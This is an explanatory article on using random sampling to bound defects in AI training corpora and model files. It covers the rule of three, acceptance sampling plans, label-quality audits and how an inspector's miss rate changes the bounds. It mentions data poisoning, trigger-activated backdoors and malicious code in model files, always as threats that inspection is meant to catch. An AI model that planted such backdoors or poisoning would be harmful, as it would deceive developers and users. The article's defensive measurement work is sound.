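# Statistical sampling for hidden defects in training data and model files

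## What a clean sample shows about defects that were not found

Statistical sampling for hidden defects means inspecting a randomly chosen part of a large collection to set an upper limit on how many flawed items the whole is likely to contain. Factories use it on deliveries of parts, and plant-health services use it on imported fruit and seedlings. The same arithmetic applies to a training corpus, the text, images or code from which an AI model learns, and to a model file, which stores the finished model mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. A corpus can hold a billion documents or more, too many for anyone to read, so whoever wants to vouch for it has to read a part and reason about the rest, or leave the reading to software.

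### Units, defects and random samples

A unit is the item an inspector draws and examines. It is usually one document in a text corpus, one example with its label in a labelled dataset, or one file in a model archive. A defect is any flaw the inspector is looking for, and prevalence is the true share of units that are defective.

Some defects are accidents. A wrong label, such as "husky" on a photograph of a wolf, teaches the model a false association, though a few such errors in a million examples rarely do much harm. Illegal or harmful content usually enters a corpus because a web crawler collected it with everything else, and a single item can be a legal problem whatever its effect on the model. Attackers introduce other defects deliberately. A poisoned document is one placed in the training data to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. A model file can contain malicious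 code, because some formats let a file run commands on the computer that opens it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Attackers can implant one through poisoned documents or by altering the weights directly.

The choice of unit affects every figure that follows. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for plant-quarantine inspection, gives a fruit, a stem, a bag or a carton as possible units, which inspectors should define consistently and keep independent of one another. In a web corpus, the unit could be a paragraph, a page or a whole site. One bad paragraph makes a long document defective, so prevalence is usually higher when measured by document than by paragraph.

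In a random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check stocks of nuclear material, specifies in its safeguards glossary that units should be selected using random-number lists or generators, not haphazard or subjective choice. An engineer who scrolls through a corpus and opens whatever catches the eye is sampling haphazardly. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) warns that the result may look random because the inspector is unaware of any bias.

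Drawing units in blocks is a less obvious departure from independent random sampling, and it can easily miss clustered defects. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents is stored in a million files of 1,000 documents each, and the only defective documents fill 1,000 of those files, for a prevalence of 0.1%. An inspector who draws 3,000 documents individually at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. An inspector who reads the same number of documents by drawing three whole files has a chance of about 0.3%.

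### The zero-defect bound and the rule of three

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every defective unit in the sample and flags no sound one. Real inspectors miss some defective units, which makes a clean sample weaker evidence that defects are rare.

Let *p* be the prevalence. A single random draw yields a sound unit with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all yield sound units with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the prevalence, the less likely a clean sample, meaning one in which the inspector finds no defects. So there is some prevalence at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, and that value is the 95% upper bound:

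(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives a version that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 2.996, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought it to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credited the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is accurate even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of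 14%. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so achieving the same bound requires about 50% more inspections.

Suppose an inspector draws 3,000 documents at random from a corpus of one billion and finds no defects. The rule of three bounds prevalence at 3/3,000, or 0.1%, and the exact formula gives 0.0998%. In a corpus this large, even that low rate amounts to about 998,000 defective documents, and the clean sample is compatible with that many.

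The figure is an upper limit, and the sample gives no reason to treat it as the likely number of defective documents. A sample of 3,000 would also be clean about 74% of the time if the corpus contained 100,000 defective documents, and every time if it contained none.

### Why the size of the sample matters and its share hardly does

The corpus size *N* does not appear in the formula, so we can learn much about that corpus from a sample of 3,000, even though it is only three millionths of the whole. Each draw has probability *p* of hitting a defect whether the remaining documents number a million or a trillion, and the evidence grows with the number of draws.

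The share of the collection sampled matters only when it is substantial, because each sound unit removed then makes a defect more likely on the next draw. Plant inspectors conventionally allow for this once the sample exceeds 5% of the lot. The effect fades quickly as lots grow, as IPPC's sample sizes show. For a 95% chance of catching an infestation of 0.1%, an inspector needs 950 units from a lot of 1,000, 2,588 from a lot of 10,000, and 2,950 from a lot of 100,000. The number levels off at 2,995 for very large, well-mixed lots.

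Inspecting a fixed percentage therefore gives too little protection on small loads and wastes effort on large ones. *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, compares this policy with using a calculated sample size, for trucks on which 10% of the boxes are infested. Under a 2% rule, an inspector opens one box on a truck of 50 and has a 10% chance of detecting the infestation. On a truck of 3,000, the inspector opens 60 boxes and has a 99.8% chance. The calculated sample is 22 boxes on the small truck and 29 on the large one, and it detects the infestation about 95% of the time on both.

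A clean sample limits the proportion of documents that could be defective, but the number this allows grows with the size of the corpus. The same 3,000 clean documents, drawn from a corpus of ten billion, would still bound prevalence at 0.1% but would allow nearly ten million defective documents. IPPC illustrates this with infested plants (1% of 1,000 units is 10, and 1% of 10,000 is 100) and suggests that authorities who want to limit the number entering should set the tolerance as a number per consignment.

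### Looking for a fixed number of defects

For wrong labels, it is usually right to bound the error rate, since a model can tolerate a small proportion of errors. But a small absolute number of poisoned documents may be enough to implant a backdoor, so an inspector looking for them needs to know how many units to examine for a good chance of finding at least one of *D* defects among *N* units.

It is easiest to follow the defects instead of the draws. If the inspector examines *n* of *N* units, any particular defect escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *D* escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Set this equal to *b*, the risk of missing them all that the inspector is willing to run, and solve for *n*:

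*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*D*)).

The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. Each defect that escapes takes up a place outside the sample, leaving one fewer for the next, so the true chance that all escape is a little below (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) work through a case with 2,500 nuclear fuel assemblies, 14 of them falsified, and a required detection probability of 90%, so that *b* is 0.1. The formula, rounded up, gives a sample of 380 assemblies, while the exact calculation gives 379. Krieger and colleagues report that the excess is never more than three units. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, report the same margin for every case that matters in nuclear safeguards.

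The number 14 in that example is based on the harm to be prevented. A thief taking 28 fuel pins from each assembly would have to open 14 assemblies to collect 8 kilograms of plutonium, the quantity at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A developer who knew how many poisoned documents an attack requires could set *D* in the same way.

For a corpus of one billion documents the formula gives these sample sizes:

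| Defective documents in the corpus | Chance that a sample of 3,000 is clean | Documents to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | about 3 million |
| 100 | 99.97% | about 29.5 million |
| 1 | 99.9997% | 950 million |

The share of the corpus inspected hardly matters for bounding a defect rate, but it determines the chance of finding at least one of a fixed number of defects, *D*. When *D* is more than a few dozen, a 95% chance requires inspecting a fraction of the corpus close to 3/*D*, so for the same *D*, doubling the corpus doubles the number of documents to inspect. In the last row of the table, where only one document is bad, the inspector has to read 95% of the corpus for a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling saves little work.

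### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the sampling procedure. If prevalence were at or above the bound, a random sample of this size would contain at least one defect at least 95% of the time. An inspector who rejects every batch whose sample contains a defect will therefore accept at most 5% of the batches that are that bad.

The probability that a batch with a clean sample is below the bound depends on how common bad batches were before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%. People often mistake the confidence level for this probability. IPPC's own standard makes the same mistake in one passage, which says that after a clean sample the confidence level "gives a probability that the tolerance level is not exceeded". Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 corpora by drawing 3,000 documents from each, and every corpus is either free of defects or defective at a rate of 0.1%. If 900 are defective,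 about 45 of those pass along with the 100 sound ones, so nearly a third of the corpora that pass are defective. If only 10 are defective, the same test at the same confidence level passes about one defective corpus in every 2,000 that pass.

To get a probability for the prevalence itself, an analyst must start with a prior, a statement of how likely each value seemed before the inspection, and update it with the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the answer depends heavily on the prior when the count is zero. In its example, a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost the same bound, but other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral can give one arbitrarily close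 to zero. A prior based on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is below 0.11%.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know and report the whole distribution instead of a single cautious bound. This is good advice when there is a track record, as there might be for labelling errors from a familiar contractor. It is harder to follow for deliberate poisoning, because past corpora are little guide to what an attacker has done to this one. A confidence bound doesn't require a guess about the attacker, but its confidence level is not the probability that the true defect rate is below the bound.

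Interpreting a clean sample requires an honest count of how many samples were drawn. If a supplier's corpus has a defect rate exactly at the bound, one sample has a 5% chance of being clean, but fourteen samples have about an even chance of including at least one clean result. The IPPC accordingly calls it unacceptable to repeat a correctly conducted sampling in the hope of a different result.

A clean sample does not prove that defects are absent, whatever confidence level is chosen. The IPPC states that sampling "cannot prove the absence of a pest from a consignment", and EPPO says the same. Unless every unit is inspected, there is always some chance that the defects are among the units not drawn. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a new blood test for a rare genetic disorder that had screened 13,000 newborns without a positive result, which put an upper bound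 of about 3 in 13,000 on the false positive rate. The test then came up positive for Casey, the daughter of one of the paper's three authors. Follow-up tests showed that she did not have the disorder, so hers was the test's first false positive.

To deal with these limits, some practitioners accept or reject a whole dataset based on a random sample, others correct the bound for defects that inspectors miss, and others screen every unit automatically and record where the data came from.

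## The case for accepting or rejecting a dataset on a random sample

Acceptance sampling treats a dataset like a delivery of parts. The buyer draws a random sample, counts the defects, and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a rule that both sides agreed in advance. This suits the most common flaws in datasets, which are wrong labels and junk documents left throughout a collection by tired annotators, unclear instructions and indiscriminate web crawling. Nobody is hiding these flaws, so they appear in a random sample at about the same rate as in the whole dataset. Recognising them takes someone who knows the task, and that person's time is expensive, so a project may only be able to afford a few hundred careful checks.

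A project that judges a dataset by checking some of its examples should know what those checks can establish. An engineer who approves a dataset after glancing at fifty examples doesn't know how often a bad dataset would have looked just as good. With a planned random sample, the project knows the error rates, meaning how often it would accept a bad dataset or reject a good one.

Manufacturers also use the method to press suppliers for better quality. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, Ford was large enough in the early 1980s to demand that its suppliers prove their production processes were under statistical control. Smaller firms could not insist on that, but they could return bad batches, which made poor quality expensive for the supplier. A company that buys labels from a contractor can apply the same pressure by returning bad batches.

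Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they aimed to place "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) gave engineers ready-made plans, which they said had already cut costs substantially in the Bell System. The practice spread during the Second World War because the armed forces had to judge huge deliveries of equipment. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces Military Standard 105D back to the wartime plans.

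### How a sampling plan works

A sampling plan consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*, the most defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. To choose them, the producer and consumer first name a defect rate that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not. The producer's risk is the probability that a batch at the acceptable rate fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a batch at the unacceptable rate passes. Manufacturers conventionally set the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%.

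For a batch much larger than the sample, the probability of acceptance at prevalence *p* is the probability of drawing *c* defects or fewer:

P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *c*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* sampled units are defective. Plotted against *p*, this probability gives the operating characteristic curve, which describes everything the plan can do. A perfect inspection of every unit would give a curve that drops vertically from 100% to zero at the agreed limit. A sample gives a slope, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

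Suppose a buyer wants batches with 1% defects to pass at least 95% of the time and batches with 5% defects to pass at most 10% of the time. If the buyer accepts a batch only when the sample has no defects (an acceptance number, *c*, of 0), the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk below 10% is 45 units, but a batch with 1% defects would pass only 64% of the time. Allowing one defect requires 77 units and raises that pass rate to 82%. Allowing two requires 105 units and raises it to 91%. With 132 units and *c* = 3, a batch with 1% defects passes about 95.6% of the time and one with 5% about 9.9%, so this plan meets both conditions.

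| True prevalence | Chance of passing: inspect 132, allow 3 | Chance of passing: inspect 45, allow 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% | 40.3% |
| 3% | 43.8% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Both plans protect the buyer equally well against batches with 5% defects. The extra 87 inspections mostly protect the supplier, whose good batches would otherwise fail about a third of the time. They also spare the buyer the cost of sending back acceptable work. Neither plan reliably accepts or rejects a batch with 2% or 3% defects, so the buyer and supplier have to agree in advance to accept either result for such a batch.

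Allowing a second sample can save work because the first sample can be smaller and is often enough to decide. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 units. The single plan inspects 134 units and accepts the batch if at most 3 are defective. The double plan first inspects 88 units, accepts the batch if at most 1 is defective, and rejects it if 4 or more are. If 2 or 3 are defective, the inspector draws another 88 units and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most 4 defective units in total. The consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad batch, is about 7.8% under both plans when 5% of the units are defective. When 1% are defective, the double plan inspects about 106 units on average and accepts slightly more of these good batches than the single plan does.

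If the producer checks every unit in each rejected batch and replaces the defective ones, the average defect rate after inspection has a guaranteed upper limit. With batches of 2,000, a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 2, that limit is about 2.7%, however bad the incoming batches are. This is because good batches contribute few defects, and most very bad batches fail and are corrected. The equivalent for labels is to relabel every batch that fails. The guarantee covers the average over many batches, so a single bad batch can still get through.

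Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, considered it unacceptable to fix the two risks at conventional values instead of letting them depend on batch size and other factors. Wrongly accepting a million bad labels does more harm than wrongly accepting a thousand, but the inspections needed to make that mistake rarer take about as much work in both cases. A dataset builder who copies 5% and 10% from a factory table has therefore not considered how much harm each mistake would do.

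### Sample sizes for annotated data

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to labelled datasets in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, and believed they were the first to do so. They assume that annotators work in batches and that an expert then marks a random sample of each batch as correct or incorrect. Most projects that check their labels use such a sample to estimate the error rate, and the researchers first calculate how large the sample must be. In a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 estimates the rate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a sample of 200 to within about 2.75 points. If the true rate is 10%, the margins are about 5.5 and 3.75 points.

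Klie and colleagues then ask how much work acceptance sampling would save. Their strict setting treats a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, with a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Their relaxed setting uses 2% and 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. Sequential sampling takes the least work in both settings. The expert checks labels one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

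The stopping rule divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable error rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. In a large batch under the strict setting, each error multiplies this ratio by 3, and each correct label multiplies it by about 0.98. The expert rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 90 and accepts it when the ratio falls to about 0.1. Five errors among the first 50 labels are enough to reject, and 113 correct labels with no errors are enough to accept. Inspection of a borderline batch could continue indefinitely, so Klie and colleagues cap the number of labels inspected at the size of the equivalent single sample.

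With that cap, sequential sampling needs about half as many checks as estimating the error rate, which is the basis for the paper's claim that acceptance sampling can save up to 50%. The figure comes from a calculation for batches of 1,000, not from a working annotation project. The comparison also slightly overstates the advantage of acceptance sampling, because only an estimate of the error rate shows how bad a rejected batch is.

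Sequential sampling needs the fewest checks when the data are clearly good or clearly bad, as simulations on two published datasets with known errors illustrate. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. Almost every simulated inspection rejected it, and under the strict setting the sequential method stopped after 92 sentences on average, while estimating the error rate took at least 803. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, 2.0% of the labels were wrong, which lies between the strict setting's two limits. The verdicts were inconclusive, and the method needed 462 checks on average, compared with at least 992 for an estimate.

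These guarantees assume that errors occur independently, which is why Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences or images instead of the individual names or boxes marked in them. They concede that the independence assumption needs more study, since one annotator's errors may well resemble each other. The guarantees also assume that the checking experts are always right. The formulas don't account for experts who pass wrong labels, so the true consumer's risk is higher than stated whenever experts miss errors.

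### What dataset builders do

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, only 18% reported an error rate. Most of these rates came from a sample, with a median size of 200, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its choice. Round numbers such as 100 or 200 were common. The survey rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers with human annotators, meaning that they reported no inspection, validation, measure of agreement between annotators or similar check. One researcher assigned the grades from what the papers reported, so a project that checked its labels without mentioning it would count as subpar. However, the survey covered popular datasets from leading conferences, which are probably better than average.

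A random sample of 200 labels is enough to tell a dataset with 1% errors from one with 5%, but too small to estimate the error rate well. If a dataset passes when at most 5 of the 200 labels are wrong, one with 1% errors passes about 98% of the time and one with 5% errors about 6% of the time. If 12 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 10%. Even a sample with no errors is consistent with an error rate of 1.5%. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 checks for publishing an error rate.

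The survey's main cautionary example is TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later checked every example and found a rate of 23.9%. Chance cannot account for a gap this large. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, give or take 15, and the creators found about 20. Either their sample was not representative, or the two sets of checkers differed in what they counted as an error or in how many they noticed. The survey concludes that samples should be larger, but a sample of 3,000 taken and checked in the same way would probably have given the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error.

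Some recent projects do have an explicit rule for rejecting a batch. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judge videos, the organisers inspect a random 20% of each batch and have a different annotator relabel the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected judgements are wrong. This is acceptance sampling, but without calculating the risks, and inspecting a fixed percentage gives less protection for small batches than for large ones. In a batch of 100, the rule means checking 20 judgements and allowing 2 errors, so a batch with 20% errors would pass about 18% of the time. In a batch of 1,000, it means checking 200 and allowing 20, and a batch with the same error rate would almost never pass.

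Other projects use samples mainly to teach annotators. The project leads for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, re-check at least 15 randomly chosen items in every 100 and send the annotators corrections with explanations. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), about half of the hate-speech datasets it surveyed had no clear account of any quality assurance.

Acceptance sampling also needs units that are plainly right or wrong, which is a problem for preference data, where annotators choose the better of two model answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses an expert's check of such data as a decision to accept or reject an annotator's work. The check works much better on a dataset where one answer is usually clearly preferable than on one where reasonable people split nearly evenly. When reasonable people are split, an expert's disagreement with a label is only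 weak evidence that the annotator was careless.

### Plans for a single batch

Most factory plans are designed for a steady stream of batches from one supplier, which lets the buyer tighten inspection after bad results and relax it after good ones. A labelling contractor's weekly deliveries fit that description, but a web crawl that a developer downloads once does not. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for batches that stand alone or come in a series too short for such adjustments. Under this standard, ISO 2859-2, part of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, the buyer chooses a limiting quality, the prevalence of defects at which a batch should have only about a 10% chance of passing. The standard's tables then give the sample size and acceptance number for each batch size.

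In ISO's worked example, a furniture maker needs 5,000 packs of screws and wants protection against 3.15% defective packs. If the packs arrive in four batches of 1,250, the buyer inspects 125 packs from each and allows 1 defective pack. If they arrive as a single batch, the buyer inspects 200 and allows 3. Using a single batch cuts the total inspected from 500 to 200 but raises the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch with 3.15% defective packs, from 8.6% to 12%. It also lets the supplier have 0.7% defective packs and still pass 95% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the smaller batches. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether a batch is one annotator's week of work or the whole dataset. If a batch has distinct parts, such as the separate crawls in a web corpus, ISO requires the buyer to sample each part in proportion to its size.

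At the strictest limit in the tables, 0.05%, the buyer of any batch above 500,000 units has to inspect 4,601 units and find no defects. This is the same zero-defect bound at 90% confidence instead of 95%, and it offers just as little protection against a few hundred poisoned documents.

ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), is for cases in which each inspection is expensive or the delay of a possible second sample does not matter. It covers financial audits as well as deliveries of goods. The buyer chooses a tolerable defect rate, a confidence level and one of three levels of trust, based on the supplier's past performance. For a 3% tolerance, 80% confidence and medium trust, the inspector first checks 63 units, accepts if none is defective and rejects if 5 or more are. If 1 to 4 are defective, the inspector checks another 228 and accepts if the two samples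 contain at most 8 defective units in total. ISO calculates that this plan takes about 162 inspections on average and needs a second sample 43% of the time.

A buyer who trusts the supplier more can inspect fewer units. At a 1% tolerance and 70% confidence, the first sample is 181 units for a supplier with no record or a bad one, and 120 for one with a strong record. Like a prior based on past results, a high trust level suits a familiar labelling contractor better than data that an attacker may have tampered with. The low confidence levels also limit what a buyer can conclude. A clean first sample of 63 puts prevalence below 2.5% with 80% confidence, but a buyer who wants 95% confidence can claim only that it is below 4.6%, well above the 2.5% tolerance.

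### Sample audits of web corpora

Researchers have used small random samples of web text effectively, mostly to describe a corpus rather than to accept or reject it. The best-known audit, by Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), covered 205 language-specific corpora from five major public datasets. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in the Lombard language of northern Italy, recounts that they examined 100 random samples from each corpus. They found that corpora for less widely used languages often had systematic faults, including text in the wrong language and unusable text. In one collection of English sentences paired with Lombard translations, only 12% of the examples were correct and usable. A small sample is enough to detect faults this widespread. With 100 examples, the margin around that figure is wide, from about 6% to 20%, but any value in that range is a reason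 to reject the collection.

The European project HPLT has inspected samples from two successive releases of its multilingual web corpus. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports an inspection of 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls in 22 languages. Pornography and text in the wrong language each made up about 0–3% of the documents in most languages, although 31% of the Asturian documents were in another language. About 10% of all texts read unnaturally, such as lists of search keywords or bad machine translations. The newer crawls from the Common Crawl archive had about half the rate of unnatural text of the other three groups, which helped the project decide which crawls to favour in its next release.

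*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) tests the premise that flaws are spread out. An AI agent searched 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic defects, and a native speaker labelled samples of what it found. The largest find was a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus. It was nearly absent from crawls before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl from 2023. This clustering does not matter if documents are drawn individually at random from the whole corpus, since 300 of them would include about 16 from the farm. The same model also identified the farm when given 300 random documents to read. But an auditor who sampled only crawls from before 2022 would have seen almost none of the farm and passed the corpus.

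The audit's own random control was much smaller. The native speaker labelled 25 documents drawn from the whole corpus and found 8% defective, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. That gives the researchers a rough baseline for comparison with their finds, but it would be a weak basis for accepting the corpus.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which covers the later HPLT release, reports confidence intervals, as Klie and colleagues recommend. Fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected between 50 and 1,000 random documents each, 348 on average. Some results were decisive, such as the finding that between 66% and 75% of the supposedly Bosnian texts were in another language, mostly Serbian. The upper limit for pornography in the English part of the corpus was 2%, which would be 360 million of its 18 billion documents.

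The table gives a narrow interval, 24% to 30%, for the share of Czech texts that are unnatural. Of the two people who checked the Czech documents, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%. The interval accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, and it includes neither figure.

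## Correcting the bound for what inspectors miss

The two Czech checkers read texts from the same corpus, so most of the gap between 34% and 1% must come from the checkers. If the lenient one had read a smaller sample and marked nothing, the zero-defect bound would have been calculated as if that checker never missed a defect. To correct for misses, practitioners still draw a random sample, but they also measure how often the inspector overlooks a defect and loosen the bound accordingly. Veterinary surveillance has long made this correction because no diagnostic test is perfect.

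An inspector may be a person, a laboratory test or an AI model. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a defective unit, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a sound one. An inspector with a sensitivity of 80% misses one defective unit in five, and one with a specificity of 98% raises a false alarm on one sound unit in fifty.

### Dividing the bound by sensitivity

Suppose for now that specificity is perfect, so every flag marks a real defect. A randomly drawn unit gets a flag only if it is defective, which has probability *p*, and the inspector notices, which has probability *s*. The chance of a flag is therefore *sp*, and *n* units all pass with probability (1 − *sp*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

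(1 − *sp*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*s* ≈ 3/(*ns*).

A clean sample bounds the share of units that the inspector would flag, which is prevalence multiplied by sensitivity. Dividing that bound by sensitivity gives a bound on prevalence. For 3,000 clean documents, the flagged share is at most 0.0998%, so with a sensitivity of 0.8 the bound on prevalence is 0.125%. In a corpus of one billion documents, that allows about 1.25 million defective ones, compared with 998,000 if the inspector missed nothing. Animal-health surveys use the same product of prevalence and sensitivity. *Important formulae for surveillance*, from the Australian veterinary consultancy AusVet, gives the chance of detecting an infection by testing *n* animals as 1 − (1 − sensitivity × design prevalence)^*n*, where the design prevalence is the level of infection the survey is designed to detect.

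The same correction applies to tests of a model's outputs. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 hostile prompts has a harm rate of at most 0.57% at 95% confidence, and a laboratory can report such bounds at no extra cost. That bound assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. If the grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises to 0.72%, and the laboratory has to pay to measure the grader's sensitivity.

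An inspector with a known miss rate can be useful even if it misses many defects, which is the best argument for this approach. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.95 who reads 3,000 documents and finds no defects bounds prevalence at 0.105%. An AI model with a sensitivity of only 0.5 that reads 60,000 documents and finds none bounds it at 0.01%. Where machine reading is cheap, the less sensitive inspector can therefore provide much stronger evidence, as long as its sensitivity has not been overestimated.

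Reading more compensates less well for missed defects when the aim is to find at least one of a fixed number. An inspector finds a particular defect only if it is in the sample and they notice it, so the probability of missing all *D* defects is about (1 − *sn*/*N*)^*D*. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, gives an example in which a vet must test 300 animals to have 95% confidence of detecting at least one of 10 infected animals among 1,000, using a procedure with 86% sensitivity. A perfect procedure would require testing 258. For 100 poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion, a sensitivity of 0.8 raises the number to inspect from 29.5 million to about 37 million. If only one document is poisoned, an inspector with the same sensitivity has only an 80% chance of finding it even after reading the whole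 corpus.

### When sensitivity is itself an estimate

A project usually estimates an inspector's sensitivity by giving the inspector units with known defects, often planted for the purpose, and counting how many the inspector finds. If the inspector finds 24 of 30, the estimate is 0.8, but an inspector with a true sensitivity of 0.65 would find at least 24 about 6% of the time.

A cautious analyst allows for chance error in both the test and the sample by splitting the 5% risk of error between them. The lower 97.5% limit on sensitivity is about 0.61, the value at which an inspector would find 24 or more of the 30 defects in the test only 2.5% of the time. The upper 97.5% bound on the flagged share is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or about 0.123%. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. Dividing 0.123% by 0.61 gives a joint 95% bound on prevalence of about 0.20%,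 twice the naive figure. In a corpus of one billion documents, that bound allows about two million defective ones.

The table applies this method to other test results, always with a clean sample of 3,000.

| Known defects found in the test | Lower limit on sensitivity | Joint 95% bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.14% |
| 240 of 300 | 0.75 | 0.16% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.61 | 0.20% |
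| 15 of 30 | 0.31 | 0.39% |
| 6 of 30 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 0 of 30 | 0 | none |

Even a perfect score on 30 known defects leaves the bound well above the naive 0.10%. Testing the inspector on another 270 known defects would lower the bound from 0.20% to 0.16% if the success rate stayed the same. Reading 270 more ordinary documents would lower it only to 0.18%. A project that puts all its effort into reading the corpus is therefore probably getting less assurance than it would if it also tested its inspectors, although good test defects take work to make.

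The joint bound is conservative. If prevalence were 0.20%, even an inspector with a sensitivity of 0.5 would return a clean sample only 5% of the time. A less cautious method averages the chance of a clean sample over a beta distribution for the uncertain sensitivity. This distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on how many known defects the inspector found and missed. *Sample Size Calculations for Surveys to Substantiate Freedom of Populations* (Johnson, Christensen and colleagues, 2004) introduced distributions of this kind for sensitivity and specificity into the planning of disease surveys. With 24 known defects found and 6 missed, averaging gives a bound of about 0.126%, barely more than the bound from dividing by 0.8.

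The averaged figure is so much lower because the possibility that the inspector's sensitivity is above 0.8 nearly offsets the possibility that it is below. Averaging makes sense for an organisation that employs many inspectors with similar test results, since their differences in sensitivity even out. A developer who relies on one AI model to read an entire corpus has no other inspectors to offset that model's weaknesses. If the model's true sensitivity is 0.61, a corpus with a prevalence of 0.126% would pass almost 10% of the time instead of 5%. The joint bound is the safer choice for deliberate poisoning, where accepting a single bad corpus may be enough to cause harm.

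A compromise is to use a low percentile of the beta distribution, such as the 5th, instead of averaging. Green (2025) suggests that a cautious user could do this in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, which describes a sample-size calculator with averaging as an advanced option. In this example the 5th percentile is about 0.67, which gives a bound of 0.15%. The limits on sensitivity and the flagged share can now each fail 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is only about 90%.

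### Freedom-from-disease surveys and cutpoints

The calculations for imperfect tests come from surveys that countries use to show that their livestock or fish are free of a disease. Cameron, in *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, a policy document on aquatic animals in Australia and New Zealand, presumes that the disease is present at or above the design prevalence until the evidence makes this implausible. A small or careless survey therefore leaves the presumption in place. Cameron lets countries choose their own tests and sampling methods, provided that the survey would have detected the disease, at the design prevalence, with at least 95% probability.

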